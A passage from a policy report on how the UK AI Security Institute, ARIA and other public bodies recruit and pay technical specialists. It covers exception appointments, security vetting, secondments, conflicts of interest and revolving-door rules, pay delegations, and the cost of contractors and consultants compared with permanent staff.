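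### How many people AISI has appointed this way

The Commission's list for April to September 2025 contains 33 appointments under class and bulk approvals, and 15 of them were at AISI. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1. The other 18 were secondments, mostly of lawyers to the Competition and Markets Authority.

The AISI jobs included heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and several software and research engineers. The list probably understates the number of exceptions at AISI, because it leaves out people below the pay threshold and anyone whose name the Commission withheld. It also covers only six months.

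Exception 1 is a slightly odd choice of category. The Commission explained in its 2024 review that these appointments depend on urgency or a short-term need and do not require special skills. DSIT's case relied heavily on special skills, which are the purpose of Exception 4. The Commission's original proposal for Exception 4 described people whose skills were "not readily available within the civil service", according to Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments*. The proposal also allowed appointments of up to two years, so the choice of category may have made little practical difference.

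The length is harder to justify because the Commission advises that temporary appointments should ideally be short and that departments should fill the posts by open competition as soon as they can. Its test is how long a department needs before it can run a competition, and AISI has since shown that it can run them for at least some technical posts. AISI could reply that nobody would leave a good job at an AI company for six months, and in one advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, it asked for people who could stay for at least 24 months. But that argument is about what attracts candidates, which is not the Commission's test.

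### What a two-year term means

AISI has used fixed-term appointments for most of its existence. In August 2024 it offered a term of 12 to 24 months in DSIT's job advert *UX Engineer*, which listed "Temporary (not fair and open)" as one of the contract types. By the end of that year it was offering senior software engineers terms of 18 to 24 months.

People on these terms get the usual salary, allowance and pension contributions. Their job ends on a fixed date, which may suit someone taking two years away from industry but is a serious drawback for someone who has to move a family to London.

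Fixed terms make it easier for AISI to change its mix of skills as AI changes, but experienced people leave at about the time they have learned how government works. Judging by the dates on the Commission's list, the 15 appointments will end between roughly spring and autumn 2027, not long after AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. AISI should be planning for this now, since the Commission expects departments to have a succession plan before they appoint anyone by exception.

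AISI can ask to keep someone for longer without making the job permanent, but at this level of pay the Civil Service Commission must approve any extension to an appointment it has already agreed. The Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* for December 2025 includes several extensions in other departments, such as three more months for a Ministry of Justice manager working on generative AI.

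The surest way to become permanent is to win an open competition for a permanent post. The researcher might lose, which is uncomfortable for someone already doing the job well. Exception 10 can avoid a second competition for "suitable candidates" who began under Exception 1, but it does not give anyone a right to stay. A manager should check with the Commission that it covers the grade before mentioning it to a candidate.

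Exception 5 lets departments rehire former civil servants without a new competition. A former secondee can be rehired this way only if they had previously won a civil service job through fair and open competition.

Existing civil servants can avoid much of this uncertainty by joining AISI on loan. They agree the terms with both departments beforehand, including the grade they will return to.

### Vetting, nationality and visas

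A class approval does not shorten security checks. In its September 2026 advert for red-team researchers, the AI Security Institute required a criminal record check and baseline security clearance before appointment. It also strongly preferred people who were eligible for the next level of clearance. The table gives the usual residence requirements from the institute's careers page.

| Clearance | Usual UK residence |
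| --- | --- |
| Counter Terrorist Check | At least 2 recent years |
| Security Check | At least 2 recent years |
| Developed Vetting | At least 10 years |

Someone who moves from California to take a 24-month post would normally qualify for a Counter Terrorist Check only about when the post ended. AISI can still employ that person, because not every role needs clearance, but it cannot assign them work that requires it.

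Some posts have much stricter clearance requirements. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead*, an August 2026 advert for people to run research teams, makes continued employment conditional on getting and keeping Security Check clearance. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, advertised in March 2026, was open only to people who already held that clearance. The job was parental cover, which was a good reason not to wait for someone to be cleared. But the successful candidate would lead AISI's efforts to recruit from technology companies, and the rule excluded most people who work at one.

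Nationality rules differ between adverts for similar work. AISI says on its careers page that it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules. Those rules admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and many Europeans with settled status. But AISI applied the ordinary rules to the research engineer post in April and the workstream leads in August, and would not sponsor visas for either.

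An American engineer already living in London would therefore not normally have been eligible for the April post, but could have applied to join the red team in September. DSIT explained only that it could use its sponsorship licence for "certain roles" and that these campaigns did not qualify. The work was similar, so the difference probably came from the recruitment route. This difference matters a good deal to AISI because several of the leading AI companies are American.

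### Secondments and who pays for them

A secondee works for the department but remains an employee of the organisation that lent them. The department can therefore take on someone whose salary it could not pay in full, if that employer is willing to pay the rest.

The senior pay control, which applies above £174,000, counts only the amount that a public body repays a secondee's employer. HM Treasury gives the example of a private sector employee on £250,000 who works full time for a public body for a year. If the public body repays the employer £100,000 and the employer bears the other £150,000, the Chief Secretary does not have to approve the arrangement.

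The table applies the Treasury's rules to this case and to three others.

| Secondment | Amount that counts | Chief Secretary's approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company employee on £250,000, full time; department repays £100,000 | £100,000 | Not needed |
| Company employee, full time; company pays everything | Nothing | Not needed |
| Company employee, half time; department repays £100,000 | £200,000 | Needed |
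| Public sector employee on £180,000, full time | £180,000 | Needed |

In the half-time case, the Treasury converts the repayment to a full-time equivalent. In the last case, it counts the whole salary because the taxpayer bears the full cost whichever public body pays it. An organisation planning a series of secondments can apply for a single delegation to cover them.

These rules cover only pay. The Commission still treats a secondment as an exception, even when the secondee has won an open competition. Its December 2025 list includes a DSIT research scientist who had won such a competition and was starting a 24-month secondment within a year of another appointment by exception.

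### When staff come from the companies AISI tests

AISI recruits from the companies whose models it examines, and its researchers often continue to work with them. In its red-team advert, it told applicants that their colleagues would include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that they might work on joint projects with Anthropic and OpenAI. A recruit from one of these companies may still own shares in it or hope to go back to work there.

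A secondment creates a closer tie. In the Treasury's example, the private employer pays 60 per cent of the salary. If that employer were an AI company, it would pay most of the salary of someone who might be testing its models. This would be hard to defend even if the person behaved perfectly. AISI would therefore be wise to take secondees from universities or from companies it does not test.

The Commission leaves these questions to the employing department, which should check for conflicts of interest before it proposes an exception. The Commission's 2024 review described one policy under which staff declare any real or apparent conflict to their director and agree how to handle it.

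The fullest public example at AISI is its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who held shares in several AI companies when he took the job in June 2023. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their value on the date he became chair, so he did not profit from any later rise. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, and agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in and not to pass on confidential information.

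These terms deal well with Hogarth's financial interests. The promise about information is harder to check, because he remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, although he agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. Applying the same approach to researchers would also cause problems. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, and if AISI kept former employees away from their old company's models, it would lose the help of the people who knew those models best.

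### When staff go back

Civil servants who want to take an outside job after leaving may need approval under the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025) explains that the rules are meant to protect the integrity of government when people move to roles outside it. They apply to senior civil servants for two years after their last day of paid employment. Departments can impose a waiting period or other conditions. For instance, DSIT restricted what the government's chief technology officer could work on before he left in December 2025 to become a consultant.

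*Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Commission has advised on applications from the most senior officials since October 2025, but departments handle those from grades below director general. AISI's director is one band below director general, so the department decides the terms on which anyone at AISI can join an AI company. It is also trying to recruit from the same companies.

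A researcher who knew AISI's unpublished tests could help a company train a model to pass them without making it safer. A long waiting period would reduce that risk but make a two-year post much less attractive to researchers who expect to return to industry. A more sensible compromise would be to require them to keep the tests confidential and bar them, for a year or so, from working on the company's dealings with AISI.

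The rules may soon change. In September 2026 the Commission published its first audit of how departments apply them. In November, after a review requested by ministers, it recommended ways to modernise them for senior civil servants. If the government extends any changes to lower grades, they could be in force by the time AISI's fixed terms start to expire in 2027.

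## Paying from outside the department: ARIA and other arm's-length bodies

AISI needs exceptions to civil service rules because its staff are civil servants. The government can avoid some of those rules by putting a technical team in a separate public body. It did this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds scientific research with a high risk of failure and pays its chief executive at least £380,000 a year.

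ARIA is an executive non-departmental public body, a type of arm's-length body with its own board and staff who are normally not civil servants. DSIT sponsors it, meaning the department funds it and accounts to Parliament for the grant.

### Why ARIA wanted different pay rules

The government modelled ARIA partly on DARPA, the American defence research agency, where programme managers choose projects and assemble teams. In Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2021), one expert witness told MPs that such agencies can hire these managers from many backgrounds and pay them outside traditional civil service rules. The witness thought this flexibility mattered because the managers have much more discretion than staff at an ordinary research funder.

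ARIA appoints programme directors for three to five years. It had 16 in September 2025, its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). Each director designs a programme, chooses and funds outside teams to do the research, and stops projects that are going badly.

High salaries are therefore a small part of ARIA's spending. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), staff cost £10.4 million that year, about 7 per cent of its net spending of £152.3 million. AISI does much of its research with its own employees, so it needs many more well-paid specialists relative to its size than ARIA does.

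### Who sets pay at ARIA

DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) sets out the relationship between ARIA and the department, and summarises the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. Under the Act, the Secretary of State appointed the first chief executive and set their pay. ARIA reports that the chair now appoints the chief executive, but the Secretary of State still sets the pay.

ARIA's chair decides the pay of the other executive directors after consulting the non-executives, but needs the Secretary of State's consent. A remuneration committee advises the board on programme directors' pay. Everyone else's pay follows a policy that DSIT approved at the start, and ARIA may need further approval to change it.

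Ministers have more control over what ARIA pays its executives than over whom it appoints. They can block an executive appointment only on national security grounds, but ARIA mentions no such limit on their power to refuse a salary.

The table compares the main controls on AISI and ARIA.

| Control | AISI | ARIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual pay remit | Applies | ARIA "will aim to follow" it |
| Senior Civil Service pay rules | Apply | Do not apply, but DSIT encourages similar awards |
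| Chief Secretary's approval above £174,000 | Needed | Not needed for 24 agreed roles |
| Recruitment | Civil Service Commission's rules | ARIA's own policy of fair and open competition |
| Employer pension contribution | 28.97% of base salary | Basic rate of 5% |

ARIA's largest pay freedom is the exemption for 24 roles, which the Chancellor granted in September 2022 for ten years. Four are executive posts, including the chief executive's. The other twenty are for programme managers, scientific staff and heads of units.

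Separately from its freedom on pay, ARIA has a single business case for its spending, so it doesn't have to ask DSIT or the Treasury to approve each research programme. It still needs DSIT's approval to change its pension arrangements or make redundancy payments.

DSIT was due to review its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) by January 2026. In June 2026, the agreement's page still showed April 2023 as its last update.

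### What ARIA pays

Kathleen Fisher, who had run one of DARPA's main offices, became chief executive in February 2026 on the same salary band as Gur. The table gives annual rates for 2025-26, but some of these people were in post for only part of the year and received less.

| Post | Salary | Performance pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | £380,000–£385,000 | £40,000–£45,000 |
| Deputy chief executive | £295,000–£300,000 | £30,000–£35,000 |
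| Chief AI scientist | £255,000–£260,000 | £25,000–£30,000 |
| Chief finance and operating officer | £180,000–£185,000 | £20,000–£25,000 |
| Chief of staff | £145,000–£150,000 | £15,000–£20,000 |

The chief executive's package, including pension contributions, is worth £440,000 to £445,000 a year. Her salary alone is more than twice the £162,500 maximum that AISI advertised for its director.

ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. The median employee earned £92,925, and the highest-paid director earned 4.6 times as much, including performance pay, down from 4.8 times the year before. The ratio is fairly low for an organisation with such a high top salary because most other staff are well paid too. A quarter of them earned £140,000 or more.

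ARIA doesn't give a separate pay figure for programme directors. Sixteen programme directors and five executives would make up about a quarter of the staff. If they are the best-paid quarter, most programme directors earn at least £140,000, though this is a rough guess. The exemption for twenty senior roles also suggests that the government expected some of them to pay more than the Treasury's 2022 threshold of £150,000.

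Below its most senior roles, ARIA doesn't clearly pay better than AISI. An ARIA employee on £140,000 gets a basic employer pension contribution of £7,000, making £147,000 in total. A level 7 researcher at AISI gets £145,000 and an employer pension contribution of about £21,600, making about £166,600 in total. ARIA also gives some staff performance pay, but the average was only £4,938.

ARIA also seems to follow the pay remit for ordinary staff. Its median pay rose from £90,000 to £92,925, an increase of exactly 3.25 per cent, which matches the headline civil service award for 2025-26. Executive pay is more flexible. The deputy chief executive had an annual salary of £190,000–£195,000 as chief product officer, and it rose by more than half in a year. A newly promoted senior civil servant normally gets a 10 per cent rise or the minimum of the new band.

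The exemption may soon cover too few executive posts. Four executive posts paid more than £174,000 in 2025-26, as many as the exemption covers. ARIA is now recruiting a chief financial officer, a chief operating officer, a chief translation officer (to turn research into products) and a chief science and technology officer. If all four hires earn more than the threshold, ARIA will have to use some of the twenty other places or ask for more.

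### What MPs and auditors have said

Early questions in Parliament were about when ARIA would publish its salaries. When asked for the senior team's pay, the minister George Freeman said the information would be published in the same way as for other arm's-length bodies (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2022). That question followed one in April, before the chief executive had started work.

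When the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned ARIA's leaders in September 2025, nobody asked about pay, although Gur's salary was then more than £380,000. The MPs focused on ethics, regional funding and how closely the Treasury supervised ARIA's spending.

Kit Malthouse, a member of the committee, asked what would stop a programme director from joining an organisation that they had funded. Gur replied that directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that ARIA was still writing its policy on departures. It planned to have a draft ready for its next board meeting, about two and a half years after ARIA came into existence. A body outside the civil service has to write its own rules on departures. If AISI became such a body, it would need them from the first day, because its staff can easily move to companies whose models they have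 tested.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, gave ARIA's 2025-26 accounts a clean opinion and had "no observations" to add. The opinion means that the audited pay figures were properly prepared and that ARIA spent its money within the rules. It doesn't cover whether £380,000 was good value, which the auditor can examine separately.

ARIA generally defends its pay by saying that it has to recruit, retain and motivate suitable people within what it can afford. Its chair, Matt Clifford, told the committee that relatively few people were qualified to be chief executive, and that 330 had applied to succeed Gur. He called them the strongest field he had seen for any job. That suggests the salary was high enough to attract good candidates, but ARIA might have found somebody just as good for less.

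Outsiders can't easily check what ARIA pays, because Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. DSIT can release documents it holds about ARIA, but ARIA itself doesn't have to release any on request. Clifford told the committee that ARIA was one of the most transparent organisations of its type, and that it would be worse for ARIA to be covered by the law but publish much less. This defence is reasonable for research, since ARIA publishes plans, proposals and contracts for some programmes. It is weaker for pay, because the accounts don't show what programme directors earn, which is the figure of most interest.

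### Most separate bodies stay under the pay controls

ARIA's freedoms are unusual, because the Cabinet Office applies the pay remit to non-departmental public bodies as well as to departments. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, is the same type of body as ARIA and has the same sponsor. Its *Pay and reward policy* states that UKRI is subject to the remit.

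Neither the remit nor the Senior Salaries Review Body's advice covers senior staff at these bodies. But the Cabinet Office expects their annual rises and performance pay to follow the principles that apply to senior civil servants, and makes the sponsoring department responsible for enforcing this.

The Treasury's control on senior pay covers every body that the Office for National Statistics classifies as central government, whether or not its staff are civil servants. A new AI institute that depended on a government grant would almost certainly be in this category. It would then need the Chief Secretary's approval to pay a researcher £180,000, as AISI does now.

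The rules are looser for public corporations, which are publicly owned but usually earn much of their income from customers. In these bodies, the Chief Secretary has to approve high pay only for the chief executive, for posts that ministers fill or approve, and for anyone paid as much as the chief executive. A public corporation whose head earned £300,000 could therefore pay a researcher £200,000 on its own authority. AISI could hardly become a public corporation without charging for its work, and charging AI companies to test their models would create a conflict of interest.

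### What a delegation allows

The usual way for a body in central government to gain more freedom is through a delegation, like the one behind ARIA's 24 roles. HM Treasury suggests three forms that a request might take:

- a total budget for senior pay over several years
- a fixed number of roles above the threshold
- a bonus scheme in which a fixed number of staff can exceed the £25,000 limit.

The applicant must describe its whole workforce, its recruitment and retention problems at each grade, its plans for replacing senior people, and its existing cost limits. The Treasury uses the recruitment data as a baseline for judging later whether the delegation helped. This is a sensible test, but a new body would have no baseline.

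The Treasury reviews each delegation regularly. If the body breaks a condition, the Treasury can fine it or withdraw the delegation.

ARIA's delegation is generous. It got ten years at the outset, whereas one of the Treasury's model requests proposes a review after three. The current rules apply only to new delegations, so ARIA should be able to keep its terms until 2032. Usually nobody under a delegation may earn more than the chief executive, but ARIA's chief executive earns so much that this rule would cause it little trouble.

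### The Alan Turing Institute

Being outside a department doesn't guarantee high pay. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is a charity that employs its own researchers. In October 2026, it advertised a permanent post at £96,000 to £115,000 for someone to lead its work on language models that Britain could control (The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*).

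Candidates for the job need an international reputation in machine learning or language processing, practical experience in several parts of building models, and a record of winning large research grants. The person appointed will set the research agenda, recruit and manage a team, help raise money, and still do technical work.

The top of that range is the same as the top of AISI's level 5, which is two levels below AISI's highest. An AISI researcher at level 7 earns £30,000 more and may not have to manage anybody. ARIA's chief AI scientist earns more than twice what the Turing post offers, though the ARIA job is at executive level.

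The Alan Turing Institute may offer academic freedom or other benefits that make up for some of the difference. But AISI, which sits inside a department and is subject to every central control, offers more for technical work than this independent institute, which is trying to recruit similar people. This suggests that the funder's willingness to pay matters at least as much as an organisation's legal status.

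### The case for making AISI a separate body

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that planned legislation would make AISI an arm's-length body, but two years later it was still part of a department.

One advantage is that AISI would no longer have to follow civil service recruitment rules. It would not need the Civil Service Commission's permission to appoint a level 5 researcher by exception, and it could probably stop applying civil service nationality rules to some jobs. Gur told the committee that ARIA had been able to sponsor foreign recruits for global talent visas, although it had to help them through the process.

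A law could also make AISI more secure. Ministers can't dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act was passed, whereas they moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in a reorganisation. Clifford said that writing ARIA's tolerance of risk into law had helped it deal with others, including the National Audit Office. He also said that the Treasury had respected the spirit of the Act and not questioned individual requests for money. Researchers deciding whether to leave a company might value that stability, especially if AISI could offer them permanent jobs.

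Independence would matter more if AISI became a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. Companies currently cooperate voluntarily. If AISI could delay a model's release, its decisions would be more credible coming from outside a department that was also trying to attract investment from the same companies.

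But even ARIA's independence has limits. When the framework came out, Coe's *How independence really works* called ARIA "sort of, almost entirely, independent". Ministers still provide its money, appoint its chair and consent to its executives' pay. They can also give it directions on national security, and that power would matter much more for a body that tests whether AI can help people build weapons.

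### The case for keeping AISI inside government

AISI would probably lose some of its access to ministers. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ARIA usually reaches other departments through its sponsors in DSIT. That is acceptable for research that may take ten years to be useful, but it would be a serious weakness if AISI found that a model about to be released could help someone attack a hospital's computers, and had to warn several departments the same day.

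Gur admitted that ARIA had at first kept too far from policy and regulation. It changed course when it found that its brain technology programme had information regulators needed. In the same session, Clifford praised the concentration of AI researchers at AISI, "across the road in DSIT", and said technical excellence gave policymakers options. His description fits the argument for keeping the researchers close to the people they advise, though he was not discussing AISI's legal status.

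Leaving its department need not stop AISI from working with secret information. The Turing's advert mentions work in classified environments, and ARIA has to employ or hire a vetted security adviser and keep in regular contact with the government's security networks. A separate AISI could make similar arrangements, but it would have to negotiate access that it may now get as part of a department, and intelligence agencies might be more cautious about sharing information with a body that ministers don't directly control.

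Setting up a new body would also take time. MPs were examining the ARIA Bill in April 2021, but ARIA did not legally exist until January 2023, and its first programme directors were not in place until that August. Clifford thought the largest delay came from a rule that ARIA could not begin without a chief financial officer. ARIA found one quickly but had to wait out her long notice period. By contrast, AISI's predecessor began work in 2023 without waiting for an Act, and the institute was advertising for researchers by that November.

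The government has recently been moving other bodies the opposite way, into DSIT. Building Digital UK, which extends broadband and mobile coverage, became a directorate of the department in November 2025 (DSIT), and the UK Space Agency joined in April 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Both had been executive agencies, which are closer to ministers than ARIA is, but the mergers suggest that the government has little enthusiasm for creating new separate bodies.

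Staff might not welcome the change either. If a level 7 researcher moved to ARIA's pension terms on the same £145,000, the employer's contribution would fall from about £21,600 to £7,250. The new body would have to raise the salary by almost £14,000 to keep the cost of the package the same. Even then, the researcher would have exchanged a guaranteed pension for one that depends on investments.

If higher pay is the main aim, AISI's department could ask for a delegation without a new law, because the Treasury's form is open to departments as well as separate bodies. Paying £200,000 instead of £145,000 to 24 researchers, the same number of roles as ARIA has, would cost an extra £1.3 million a year before pensions and National Insurance, or about 2 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. The department would first have to either persuade the Treasury not to use the director's salary as the limit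 or raise that salary too.

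## Buying the skills instead: contractors and consultancies

A department that can't offer a high enough salary can pay a company to supply the skills instead. This is very common in government technology. Public bodies spent £26 billion on digital and data in 2023. Around £5 billion, less than a fifth, went on permanent staff, while £14.5 billion, or 55 per cent, went to contractors, IT consultants and companies running services. The government published these figures in its *State of Digital Government Review* in January 2025 and included them in its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026).

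### What departments can buy

The Cabinet Office divides outside help into four types, which the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) describes:

- Contingent labour: contractors, agency workers and other temporary staff who join the department's own teams and do its ordinary work.
- Consultancy: advice for a limited time from people who stay outside the department's structure.
- Professional services: work for a limited time that is mostly not advice, such as training or routine legal work.
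- Managed services: a company runs all or part of a process, such as IT support.

Departments usually pay contractors by the day and pay a fee for a managed service. The Cabinet Office expects them to pay consultants for a defined output, but many consultancy contracts are still based on time and materials. The government's chief commercial officer told MPs in December 2025 that he was trying to change this.

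Some contracts cover several types at once. The Home Office's largest consultancy contract, for a £51 million mobile communications programme, includes services that would not normally count as consultancy.

A department can also find contractors through a "neutral vendor", an intermediary that draws on many specialist suppliers. DSIT signed a three-year contract with one in November 2025, mainly to supply digital specialists to GDS. Contracts Finder (2025) values the contract at £97 million, which works out at about £32 million a year, or half of AISI's budget. Arm's-length bodies also buy in staff. DSIT (2025) reports that UKRI, the research funder, received approval for a £149.5 million contingent labour contract in June 2025.

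Departments can buy whole teams through the Crown Commercial Service's *Digital Specialists and Programmes* agreement, but they must not use it to cover a temporary staff shortage when the work has no clear deliverables.

### The cost of a contractor and an employee

According to the State of Digital Government Review, the average contractor in central government costs three times as much per year as the average civil servant. Across the public sector, contractors made up about 18 per cent of headcount and 40 per cent of its cost, which also works out at about three to one per head.

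The difference is smaller if the employee is a well-paid engineer. The table shows what three permanent specialists cost, using the 2026 pay figures given earlier. It adds an employer pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary and employer National Insurance at 15 per cent of all pay above £5,000. The last column divides the total by 220 days, roughly a working year after holidays.

| Employee | Pay with allowance | Employer pension | National Insurance | Total | Cost per day |
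| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home Office Grade 7, largest allowance | £80,400 | £18,200 | £11,300 | £109,900 | £500 |
| AISI level 5, minimum | £105,000 | £17,900 | £15,000 | £137,900 | £627 |
| AISI level 7 | £145,000 | £21,600 | £21,000 | £187,600 | £853 |

A contractor on £500 a day would cost £110,000 for 220 days, almost exactly the same as the Home Office engineer. At £1,000 a day, the contractor would cost £220,000. These rates are approval thresholds rather than market prices. The Department of Health and Social Care sends requests for contractors at £500 a day or more to a review panel, and in 2022 the Cabinet Office began requiring its approval for contractors at £1,000 a day or more.

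A contractor would have to charge about £1,500 a day to cost three times as much as the Home Office engineer. The three-to-one average probably reflects seniority as well as price, because departments' permanent staff include many junior people. A department that replaces its contractors with engineers on large allowances would therefore probably save much less than two-thirds of the cost.

The comparison leaves out any VAT and any agency fee on top of the day rate. It also omits the cost of recruiting and training an employee, sick pay, possible redundancy payments, and the harm done while a post is empty. It assumes that the two people are equally good and that the department needs them all year. If the work lasts six months, a contractor on £1,000 a day costs £110,000, the same as employing the Home Office engineer for a full year.

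### The £105.5 million estimate

In May 2026 Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, estimated that the digital pay framework could save £105.5 million a year if departments adopted it "and thereby substitute contingent labour", as Beyond the Vote quotes him. The saving depends on more departments paying the allowances and then letting contractors go.

The government had previously mentioned a much larger saving, of up to £500 million a year. Catherine Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs it could be achieved by meeting the 10 per cent target for digital staff, which would involve replacing 7,000 contractors and consultancy employees with civil servants, according to Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*.

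Little's figures imply a saving of about £71,000 per person. If each replacement cost as much as the Home Office engineer, the contractors would be charging about £820 a day, which seems plausible for experienced technologists.

At £71,000 each, saving Mian's £105.5 million would mean replacing about 1,500 people. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Little was describing the whole expansion of the digital workforce, including new training schemes, whereas Mian's figure covers only the pay framework. Mian's figure is therefore the better guide to what higher pay alone might save.

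### Why managers choose the dearer option

Departments told the National Audit Office that pay restrictions and occasional hiring restrictions made it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff, and that they sometimes used consultants and contractors to fill the gaps. Contractors do not count towards headcount or the pay remit, so a manager can often hire one when a permanent post is impossible.

Suppose a manager has £250,000 to spend on a senior engineer but no vacant post. The manager can't employ the Home Office engineer for £109,900, but may be able to hire a contractor for £220,000. The project goes ahead and headcount stays the same, but the department pays twice as much. From the manager's point of view this is sensible, since the alternative is no engineer.

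The government removed its cap on the size of the civil service in 2024, and Little confirmed in December 2025 that there was still none. But five months later Mian suggested exempting trainee programmes from headcount limits, so departments evidently still face limits of some kind. They also have to cut the civil service's administrative costs by 16 per cent by 2030, which makes it harder to create new posts.

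The way the Treasury divides budgets may add to the problem. Capital budgets pay for creating or buying assets, such as a new computer system, while resource budgets pay for day-to-day costs, including most salaries. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) reports that 43 to 46 per cent of digital spending comes from resource budgets, and recommends raising that share to 75 per cent. A manager with three years of capital funding can pay contractors to build a system, but may have no lasting budget for employees to run and improve it.

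The clearest case of headcount policy conflicting with saving money is the Government Consulting Hub, an in-house consultancy that the Cabinet Office opened in 2021. The hub charged departments for its work, and Little told MPs that it had saved around £4 million compared with using private consultants. The previous government closed it in January 2023 to reduce the number of civil servants, but any department that then hired a private firm for the same work probably paid more.

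Little said the hub had not been open long enough to judge how good it was, and that about 40 people could hardly match the range of skills in a global consultancy. (The National Audit Office puts the hub's staff at 70 to 100.) The government still has some smaller in-house teams. One, the Complex Transactions Team, gives departments commercial advice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero had used it 13 times for work that would probably have gone to consultants in the past.

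### How much the government spends on consultants

The usual official figure for central government's consultancy spending in 2022-23 is £1.36 billion. The table compares it with figures from three other sources that the National Audit Office examined. None of the amounts is adjusted for inflation.

| Source | 2017-18 | 2022-23 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departments' annual reports | £0.94bn | £1.34bn | 43% |
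| Departments' returns to the Treasury | £1.33bn | £1.36bn | 2% |
| Oxygen Finance, which analyses published invoices | £1.49bn | £1.68bn | 13% |
| Jaggaer, which analyses procurement records | £1.40bn | £2.23bn | 59% |

Officials defended the lower figures at the December 2025 hearing by arguing that outside companies often count everything a firm such as KPMG does as consultancy, when much of it is not (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). That is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap.

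But the official figures have weaknesses too. A Treasury official described the annual reports as the audited measure of spending, but a National Audit Office director then pointed out that the consultancy figure is in the front part of each report, where auditors provide less assurance. Departments also define consultancy in different ways, and the Ministry of Defence had recently recorded a large contract mainly as consultancy when most of it was professional services.

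### Whether the controls worked

From 2010, consultancy contracts needed Cabinet Office approval if they were worth £20,000 or more or lasted at least nine months. By late 2022 the Cabinet Office was reviewing 416 requests a quarter for consultancy and professional services. Spending still rose between 2017-18 and 2022-23 according to all four sources, although Brexit and the pandemic account for some of the increase.

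Little told the committee that nearly every request had reached the Cabinet Office very late, and that officials approved most of them because it was too late to do anything else. The government withdrew these controls in 2023, leaving only a general check on commercial contracts, which now applies to those worth more than £20 million.

The new Labour government brought back tighter rules in 2024, but this time departments apply them. Consultancy contracts above £100,000 or longer than three months need approval from the department's accounting officer, and those above £600,000 or longer than nine months need approval from a minister.

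Departments spent £910.6 million on consultants between July 2024 and March 2025, £602.7 million less than they had planned, according to *Consultancy spend* (Trendall, 2026). The government's target for those nine months was a reduction of £550 million.

That is a 40 per cent cut from planned spending. At the same rate, departments would have spent about £1.21 billion over a full year, about a tenth less than the £1.36 billion they spent in 2022-23. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same organisations and departments don't spend evenly through the year, but it suggests that actual spending fell by much less than the official saving implies.

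Departments could also reduce their consultancy figures by putting the same work in another category. Little replied that departments planned for spending on consultancy, professional services and contingent labour all to fall, by a total of more than £1.17 billion in real terms by 2030. But these were forecasts, and the committee was not persuaded. In March 2026 it concluded that without consistent data the government "cannot set meaningful targets", according to Markson (2026), in *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*.

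In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government agreed to provide three years of figures for all types of outside help and an internal audit of 15 organisations that spend a lot on consultants. UK Parliament's *Government's use of external consultants* records that in July the Cabinet Office sent the committee figures on professional services and each department's largest suppliers. This gives MPs a better chance of telling whether departments have cut spending or just moved it to other types of outside help.

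### Tax rules for contractors

Many contractors work through their own limited companies, which used to let them pay much less tax than an employee doing the same job. The IR35 tax rules are meant to prevent this. Since April 2017, a public body has had to decide whether each of these contractors would count as an employee if it had hired them directly. If so, the organisation that pays the contractor's company must deduct income tax and National Insurance, much as it would for an employee.

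The rules removed a tax advantage, but contractors can ask for a higher day rate to make up for it, and the department then bears some of the cost. It is hard to tell how much the rules reduced the use of contractors. GDS relied much less on interims in 2018 than in 2016, but it was also recruiting more permanent staff then. DSIT's £97 million contract suggests that the rules have not ended demand for contractors.

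### When buying in makes sense

Buying in skills works best when a department needs them briefly, rarely or very soon. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero spent about £160 million on consultants in 2024-25, including for advice on carbon capture and on financing the Sizewell C nuclear power station. Few departments finance nuclear power stations often enough to need a permanent team, and the department's commercial director argued that building some of these skills permanently would be poor value.

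In a National Audit Office survey, 86 per cent of officials who responded called consultants' contribution valuable. However, only 48 people answered the question, and they worked in commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so they may have been inclined to defend their own decisions.

The main drawback is that knowledge leaves with the supplier. Departments often wait until the end of a contract to arrange a handover, when everybody is busy with the next problem. Australia and France require a knowledge transfer clause in every consultancy contract. Teams that mix civil servants with the supplier's staff can also help, because the civil servants learn during the work. The Health and Safety Executive used such teams successfully to set up the Building Safety Regulator.

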